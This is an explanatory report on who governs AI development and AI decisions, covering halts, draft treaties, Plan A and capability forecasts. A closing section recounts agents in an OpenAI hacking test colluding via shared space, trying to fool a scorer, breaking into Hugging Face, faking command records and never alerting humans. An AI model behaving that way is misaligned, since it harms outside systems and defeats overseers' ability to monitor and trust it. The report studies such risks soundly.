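# Political authority over AI: halting it, steering it, and deciding what AI may decide

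## The two questions and where power over AI lies now

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as writing, programming or diagnosing illness. Political authority over AI involves two questions: who may make binding decisions about how AI develops, and which binding decisions AI systems may make for people. Governments already exercise some authority over development through export rules for computer chips and a growing body of law for AI companies. AI's role in public decisions is now a practical question too, because models that once only answered questions now carry out long tasks with little supervision.

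### Technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models handle many kinds of task, unlike a chess program. The frontier moves quickly. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the US company Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. These are the task lengths at which each model succeeds half the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) therefore defines frontier AI by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. This keeps the definition current but makes more work for regulators, because someone has to test each new model to find out whether a rule applies to it.

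Compute means the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips, often with Nvidia's H100 as the unit. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. These chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Training, in which a model learns from data, needs far more chips at once than running the finished model does. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Plans for restraining AI mostly target training because a large data centre is much easier to find than a copy of a file.

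Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A failure of alignment came to light in July 2026, during security tests at OpenAI. About 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, found ways to exchange messages through shared infrastructure. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, recounts that agents eventually left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defining alignment by what people intend also raises the political question of whose intentions count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that these intentions may belong to developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A model that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes, for example, would count as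 aligned with the dictator.

Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician, but could not plan a hospital's budget or negotiate a treaty, would not qualify. Some definitions are broader. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the definition behind the statement as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A ban that used "most" would apply earlier than one that used "virtually all".

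Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. AI already does part of this work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

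Anthropic said of full recursive self-improvement, "we are not there yet". Yang, a researcher, gave Der Spiegel (2026) two reasons for a similar view: humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and models are not yet good enough at judging their own results. Both assessments date from mid-2026, and models' judgement is improving. In 129 cases where a colleague had gone down a wrong track, Anthropic's researchers asked models for a better next step. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Where the human's choice was good, models did better only about 20% of the time. If AI systems took over the remaining work, the supply of compute would largely set the pace of progress, and legislatures would have less time between model generations.

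### Two separate questions

Political authority over AI involves two questions: who controls the development of AI, and who makes society's decisions once capable AI exists. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* covers both when it describes authority passing "from citizens to machines, and from public debate to private hands". Answering one question does not settle the other, as the case of a welfare office shows.

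| | AI decides benefit claims | Officials decide benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| The state halts frontier AI | The office automates its work with models that already exist | The office keeps its caseworkers, and existing models serve private users |
| Companies race | Each new model takes over more kinds of claim | Models keep improving, but the law reserves every claim to a human |

All four combinations are coherent, and a person can support a halt for reasons unrelated to welfare offices. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, because most organisations have barely begun to use the models they can already buy, so the top left cell is less odd than it may look.

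The two questions also have different decision-makers. A few companies and governments can affect the pace of frontier AI, while every ministry, court and school board has to decide what to do with the available models, often by signing a contract. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) proposes that before signing, a public body should explain in plain language which data the system will use, who can access them and who has the power to switch the system off when it fails.

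The two questions are logically independent, but they can affect each other in practice. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain it. A state whose hospitals and tax offices run on AI will find restrictions harder to impose. Automation could also change the balance of power between rulers and ruled. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes here for himself, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that rulers have always needed the willing cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He warns that autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and revenue from data centres could remove that need. He fears a concentration of power, in which a person or small group gains control over others that no institution can check. This could happen through control of AI's development or through the automation of government,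 which is the main reason for studying the two questions together.

### Options for the development of AI

Proposals for the first question combine five basic options:

- Racing: companies or states build more capable frontier AI as fast as they can, in order to stay ahead of rivals.
- Steering: a government makes rules on how companies build and use AI but sets no limit on its capability or pace. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release is one such rule.
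- Slowdown: a binding limit on the pace of capability gains lets development continue. A government might, for instance, cap the yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs.
- Halt: a binding rule stops work that raises the capability of frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met.
- State command: a government owns, runs or directs AI development itself.

These do not form a single scale from permissive to strict. State command determines who develops AI but not how fast, so a government could take over the laboratories either to race or to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" that combines state command with racing. In it, the US government tries to reach advanced AI first and then control its development worldwide. The paper's "Light-Touch" scenario is close to a private race with a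 little steering. In "Threat of Sabotage", AI advances slowly because states threaten to wreck one another's projects, whereas in a slowdown a binding rule would limit the pace. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt. They regard every other course as unacceptably dangerous, but their account of the options is useful even to readers who disagree.

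A voluntary pause by one company does not count as "binding". Anthropic observes that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company leads. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that verification, the parties to an agreement would need a way to check each other's compliance across several countries.

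Some proposals would stop only part of AI development. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is narrower than a halt on all frontier AI, because companies could keep improving models below that level. It is also harder to enforce, because developers cannot always predict what a larger model will be able to do.

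Someone undecided between the stricter options doesn't have to choose yet. Barnett argues that slowing, steering and halting AI require largely the same infrastructure, because in each case a government must be able to monitor what large collections of chips are doing. This is true only if the government wants high assurance, since a steering regime that relies on lawsuits after the fact, or on companies' own safety reports, can do without most of the monitoring.

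### Options for public decisions

The second question has four options, which differ in how much authority humans give up. In a human decision, an official decides without a recommendation from AI. With AI advice, a system recommends and the official decides. Under delegation, an AI system makes a class of decisions, but a human institution can review them and take back the power to make them. For example, the welfare office might let a model approve routine claims while caseworkers hear appeals and the minister keeps the power to switch it off. Handover gives AI systems final authority, so no human institution can reverse their decisions. Reserved decisions, which law or agreement requires a human to make, are a category that cuts across these options.

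It matters whom AI helps, as well as how much authority it is given. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) accepts that independent judges may choose AI models for their own work, but opposes using AI to automate the decisions of a central authority. Judges who each choose their own tools can still disagree with one another, whereas a ministry that ran one model for all their cases could change every ruling by changing the model.

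The options are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist and a credit officer who studies a risk score. Each makes the final decision, but the system has already selected what they see and in what order. This is formally advice, though it is hard to distinguish from delegation if the person deciding almost never departs from the recommendation.

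Delegation can gradually become handover in a similar way. Fortunato argues that each transfer of a task to an AI agent may be reasonable, yet together the transfers may leave humans with formal authority but not effective control. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for when over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions undermines human control. Suppose the welfare office dismisses its caseworkers after ten smooth years. The minister still has the legal power to take the decisions back, but nobody is left who knows how to make them. A delegation therefore remains a delegation only while the institution has the staff, knowledge and time to use its power of review.

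Much of the public argument concerns the far end of this range. In November 2026, during a dispute among AI company leaders over handover, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected surrendering human free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, distinguishes whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of the work, analysis and decision-making that people do now. Only the first question concerns handover, but both concern legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from the ability to enforce them. For example, a model could decide benefit claims more accurately than any official and still lack that right.

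### Who holds power in December 2026

The companies that train frontier models decide what to build, when to release it and to whom. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Stanford University index that Daly cites. The five developers that Epoch AI places at the frontier of compute are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, all American or part of American groups. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, so the owners of data centres also have power over AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese developers have much less compute. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over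 $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

States make the laws, grant or refuse licences, and run the courts that can fine a company or order it to stop, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn safety practices into legal duties. But only a few governments have power over much of the industry. About 72% of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, reports that the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment. Their governments can therefore restrict what others build. China's government has leverage because it controls access to a large market. According to the think tank Brookings, US officials blocked exports of Nvidia's H20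 chip in April 2025 and agreed to license them in July, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it. Neither government controls the trade completely. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of some 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Many states also lack the means to check what developers do. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation and verification, and that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

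## What a halt would consist of

People use the word "pause" for at least four arrangements. A company can stop its own work, which binds nobody else. Governments can ban some kind of work for a fixed term, or ban it until stated conditions hold. Both bans are halts. Governments can also cap the pace of progress, which is a slowdown.

| | What it forbids | Who must obey | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
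| A company stops alone | Whatever the company chooses to give up | That company | When its managers change their minds |
| Fixed-term moratorium | A stated kind of work, such as training above a size limit | Every developer in the participating countries | On a set date, unless governments renew it |
| Prohibition until conditions hold | A stated kind of work or result, such as superintelligence | Every developer in the participating countries | When an authorised judge finds that the conditions hold |
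| Cap on pace | Capability above the current ceiling | Every developer in the participating countries | In steps, as governments raise the ceiling |

A halt by one company or country works only until a rival catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. A single American company that paused would probably gain less time than either, since its closest competitors are other American companies. The detailed proposals therefore start from an agreement between governments.

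### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 had tens of thousands of signatures by the end of that year. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions are met, or by what measure. That is normal for a petition, but a government that wanted to turn it into law would have to specify both.

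Scientific consensus is hard to determine. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers giving the decision to a standing council of experts, which might estimate, for example, how likely unrestricted development is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. A government could reasonably reject the council's answer because it weighs mass unemployment against extinction differently or tolerates more risk, and a government that foresees such a clash may refuse to sign. Finke also considers giving the council narrower questions, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, such as whether anyone can prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement. Other experts could check such a proof, but it would cover only one property of one kind of system, and superintelligence might be dangerous in some other way. Finke expects that the easier a condition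 is to verify, the less closely it will tend to track the real danger.

A law could also tie the end of the ban to a survey of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the main AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. The ban could end once that share fell below, say, 5%. But many AI researchers work for companies that would profit from lifting it. Finke warns that people with a stake in AI will try to satisfy whatever condition a treaty contains, regardless of its purpose, and that opponents of AI may try to keep the restrictions after the danger has passed.

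Public support is easier to measure, by referendum, parliamentary vote or opinion poll, but someone has to decide whose support counts. According to Finke, polls suggest that people in the United States and Britain would back limits on AI, but there is little data from most countries. If only the public of the country building superintelligence had to agree to lift the ban, everyone else would share the risk without a vote, but requiring every country's public to agree would let any one country keep the ban in force indefinitely.

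### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a possible treaty for such a prohibition. Under Article I, each party must not develop or deploy superintelligence, must prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and must not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that test to a model in training, so anyone who exceeds the treaty's numerical limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the prohibition depends mostly on those limits.

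| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are lower than the amount of computation used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could go on using those models, since copies of many are already public and no treaty could recall them, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit computation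 instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The treaty's technical body could also authorise larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

Article V requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters, move them and submit a register, which they then update at least every 90 days. OpenAI had about 100,000 times as much compute as the threshold at the end of 2025. Such a low threshold makes sense given the training limits. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at full speed. The owner of an unregistered cluster that size could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week, but would need about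 two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban starts.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the training limits. Scher and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and an unregistered cluster could complete that run in a week. A single discovery can also cut the computation needed suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind current language models, did by a factor of about seven. The parties would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the treaty's checks, while exempting narrow applications. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments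 to monitor, partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

The United States and China would start as the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the full text soon. They propose a staged rollout that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds obligations until the whole agreement is in force, much as arms control developed. But algorithms would keep improving while negotiators worked through the early stages, so a training limit that was cautious when proposed could be too high by the time it took effect.

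### Plan A and its alternatives

The most detailed proposal for a cap on pace is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the AI race ends in catastrophe. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but it is meant as a recommendation and assumes that the US government makes the choices it recommends. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040.

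Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, explained the terms in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Both countries would ban the rapid recursive self-improvement that would otherwise follow once AI automates AI research. They would let companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, so that no single project holds an overwhelming lead. They would also arrange for any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, so that a renewed race would start with no more compute than before.

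Plan A would make research public. Kokotajlo told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity, including training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Plan A would therefore publish the kind of research that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid.

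The cap limits AI capability. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries raise the cap together from the early 2030s and then stop in the middle of the decade, when AI matches the best human experts. Very large numbers of these expert-level systems then work on alignment under guard. If they fail to solve it, the stop can continue indefinitely, so Plan A contains a halt within a slowdown. If they succeed, there is a limited handover around 2040, in which AI systems receive final authority over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and human governments keep control of ordinary policy.

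Economic growth continues because the deal limits how capable each AI system is but lets companies run many copies. In the scenario, growth in gross domestic product (GDP) reaches about 85% by 2032–33, after which governments cap it at roughly one doubling a year by rationing compute and robots. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a public dividend supports the rest. These figures are based on the assumptions that machines can do nearly all human work and that their numbers grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), is broadly sympathetic to the plan but finds the economic projections too optimistic. He thinks the plan could survive much slower growth.

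The authors compare Plan A with four other courses an American president might take around 2029. Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in order of speed.

| Plan | Deal with China | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| D, race | None | Companies go as fast as they can |
| C, burn the lead | None | The United States slows by a few months, but stays ahead |
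| B, fight China | None | As in C, and the United States also holds China back by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A, coordinated slowdown | Verified limits and open research | Both countries raise a shared ceiling, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| S, shut it all down | A ban on new models | Capability stops rising, but people keep using existing models |

The size of the American lead, which Kokotajlo put at about six months, limits Plans B and C. In the sketches of B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let China check American compliance. Only Plan S is a halt from the start. None of the five plans puts the government in command of AI development, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government frightened of superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Kokotajlo told Lawfare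 that the scenario should have included serious domestic regulation before the deal, because he now thinks American rules would make an agreement with China easier to reach.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends largely on how long an agreement can last. Kokotajlo expects any shutdown to break down eventually, and fears that a secret project could overtake countries that had stopped completely. He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if it proved more stable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers Plan S because he expects that people who rely on AI to solve alignment will settle on wrong answers. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

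The plan is more precise about monitoring than about decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan is only half of a deal because it lacks decision procedures. Two governments that can see every training run may still disagree about whether to raise the ceiling. The draft treaty does have a rule for such disagreements, which is that any change requires consensus. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubts that the ceiling would hold, arguing that millions of expert-level systems would produce superintelligence within a few years. Plan A addresses this by controlling what those systems may work on, so stopping at expert level depends on supervising the systems as well as companies.

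### How a halt could end

Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions until alignment research had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that its methods worked for superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. They suggest this could take decades. Past treaties offer little guidance on writing such terms. Finke examined international agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most exit provisions in these agreements deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

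The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a useful comparison. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It ran for 15 years from 1994, whether or not nuclear war had become less likely, and a party could withdraw early if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. As Alexander recounts, tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of its successor, New START, in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. When an arms treaty lapses, each side still has to build more warheads before the balance changes. If a halt on AI lapsed, development could resume faster, because developers might already have the chips and need only permission to use them.

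Finke distinguishes two kinds of exit. A relaxation condition loosens the treaty's limits, for example by raising the amount of computation that developers may use, while a termination condition ends the treaty for good. Relaxing the limits in small steps lets governments see the effects of each increase before they allow the next. A fixed expiry date is simpler and unambiguous. But developers who expected the treaty to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to press for it to lapse.

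Finke recommends that the parties agree to a halt for a fixed term and immediately set up a new organisation, which would specify at the end of the term what would make further development safe. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the case of an outside country that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond before that country's centre was ready. Governments could sign before they agree on what safety means, but they would have to accept exit terms that have not been written yet.

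The rule for deadlock may matter more than the wording of the conditions. Scher and colleagues' draft requires both the United States and China to agree to any permanent change to the limits, so either country can keep the halt going by withholding agreement. If a treaty instead expires unless the parties renew it, either country can end the halt by refusing to renew. A government that fears superintelligence more than delay should prefer the first rule, and one that fears delay more should prefer the second.

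A halt may also end because the people in power change. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China begin by favouring something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went better on average than exercises without a deal. But in roughly two of them, the players restricted compute without opening up research and made little progress on alignment over several years. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises reflect what participants find plausible and can't establish how likely it is, but they illustrate how a halt can last for years without making it safer to resume development.

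### A better algorithm and no large training run

If a halt means a binding stop to work that raises the capability of frontier AI, it has to cover research on algorithms as well as large training runs. For example, a laboratory might discover a learning algorithm that needs a hundredth of the usual computation, having tested it on only a few chips. No existing model would become more capable, but anyone who knew the algorithm could build a frontier model far more cheaply. If the halt didn't cover such discoveries, progress would continue in every respect except the size of training runs. A limit on training compute alone is therefore a slowdown. Finke accepts that such a limit does not pause development by itself, because data and algorithms keep improving.

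The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't clearly cover this laboratory, which has not built superintelligence and may not be trying to. The draft treaty would allow the laboratory's small test runs but ban its research. If the discovery leaked, the treaty's director-general could immediately lower the training limits for 30 days, and the Executive Council could then keep the lower limits in place. To offset a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP and monitoring at 10²⁰ FLOP, an amount 16 H100s can perform in under two hours, so inspectors would soon have to watch small offices and private homes.

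Under Plan A, the laboratory would have to work in the open. Regulators might forbid the use of its algorithm, but secret projects would also learn about it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic proposed restricting the circulation of AI research, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he was open to them if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised secret research together, both governments would learn the algorithm and each could run it without the other's knowledge. Secrecy would therefore keep the algorithm from other projects, but not from the two states best able to use it.

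A variant from the same discussion, "Plan A*", would let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of chips instead. Its proponent thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A laboratory that found a much better algorithm would have broken no rule, and safety would depend on that algorithm still needing more chips than anyone could get. One commenter guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a breakthrough without large experiments would be unusual, but a halt meant to last for decades would have to hold even if one occurred.

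A halt has become harder to enforce since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025. They assumed that AI research depended on a limited number of skilled people, whom governments could interview. AI agents such as Anthropic's can now design experiments too, and they can run on chips that aren't used for training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can do much of AI development, governments would need to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. A halt begun after that point would have to restrict what customers may ask existing models to do, whereas Plan A promises to keep customers' use private.

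## The argument for halting, premise by premise

Advocates of a halt disagree about its terms, but most of them share an argument with four premises:

1. AI beyond human control may come soon.
2. Present methods cannot make it safe.
3. Companies and states in a race will not stop by themselves.
4. People would use the time gained by a halt to lower the risk.

If all four premises are true, governments have a strong reason to impose a halt, though they would still have to weigh the risk against the downsides of delay. If dangerous AI were decades away, governments could wait. If developers were willing to stop, nobody would have to force them. And if nobody used the extra years to reduce the danger, a halt would only postpone it.

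### AI beyond human control may come soon

Much of the evidence about speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time of tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The figure measures task difficulty, not how long the model works unattended, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

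METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

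Individual estimates of horizons this long are imprecise, because METR has timed people on only a few of the longest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, when a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. The November figure is close to that forecast, although the tasks have changed.

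METR has also studied how much AI speeds up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

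The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. Its July scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2030 without intervention. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI researchers that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their more elaborate model gives February 2027, but only after they discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, which is a reason to trust its new date less.

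Faster research doesn't have to lead to an explosive feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks the evidence strongly supports an earlier date for automation, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit the acceleration that follows. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which he believes society could not handle.

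The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to AI. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that each generation of models has been better than the last across many skills at once, including problems that Pinker had cited as evidence of AI's limits, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human level. This is a strong answer to the claim that AI won't improve. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, since a drug trial takes time however clever its designer. But most experiments in AI research run on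 computers, so the limit there is compute, a bottleneck that Davidson considers plausible.

A different group of sceptics, led by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects spread over decades as organisations learn to use it. METR's latest tests give them some support. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

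Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not protect anyone from a system that a few AI companies build and use themselves, and those companies adopt new models immediately. The models' weak judgement would slow those companies, if it lasts. The evidence therefore makes it plausible, though far from certain, that AI will take over most AI research within a year or two. Whether people could still control such AI depends on how well developers can shape its behaviour.

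### Present methods cannot make it safe

The best-documented failure of control so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

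OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw, without contacting the others. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a shared space where they could leave messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

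One agent coordinated others and gave them hundreds of assignments. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, apparently as small tests of the technique. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

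Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents, however, were trying to pass an unusual test. It set impossible tasks, ran without the normal safeguards against hacking, and relied mostly on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had also trained its agents to cooperate in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour. On this reading, developers need better tests and stronger barriers, but they can keep building.

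There is also evidence that training works. Transluce, an independent lab that evaluates AI, ran a study with 690,853 simulated users in distress, Platformer reports. OpenAI's older GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of the relevant chats, and its newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. Yet about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model can behave well in conversation and badly on a long, competitive task, so success in one setting is weak evidence about another.

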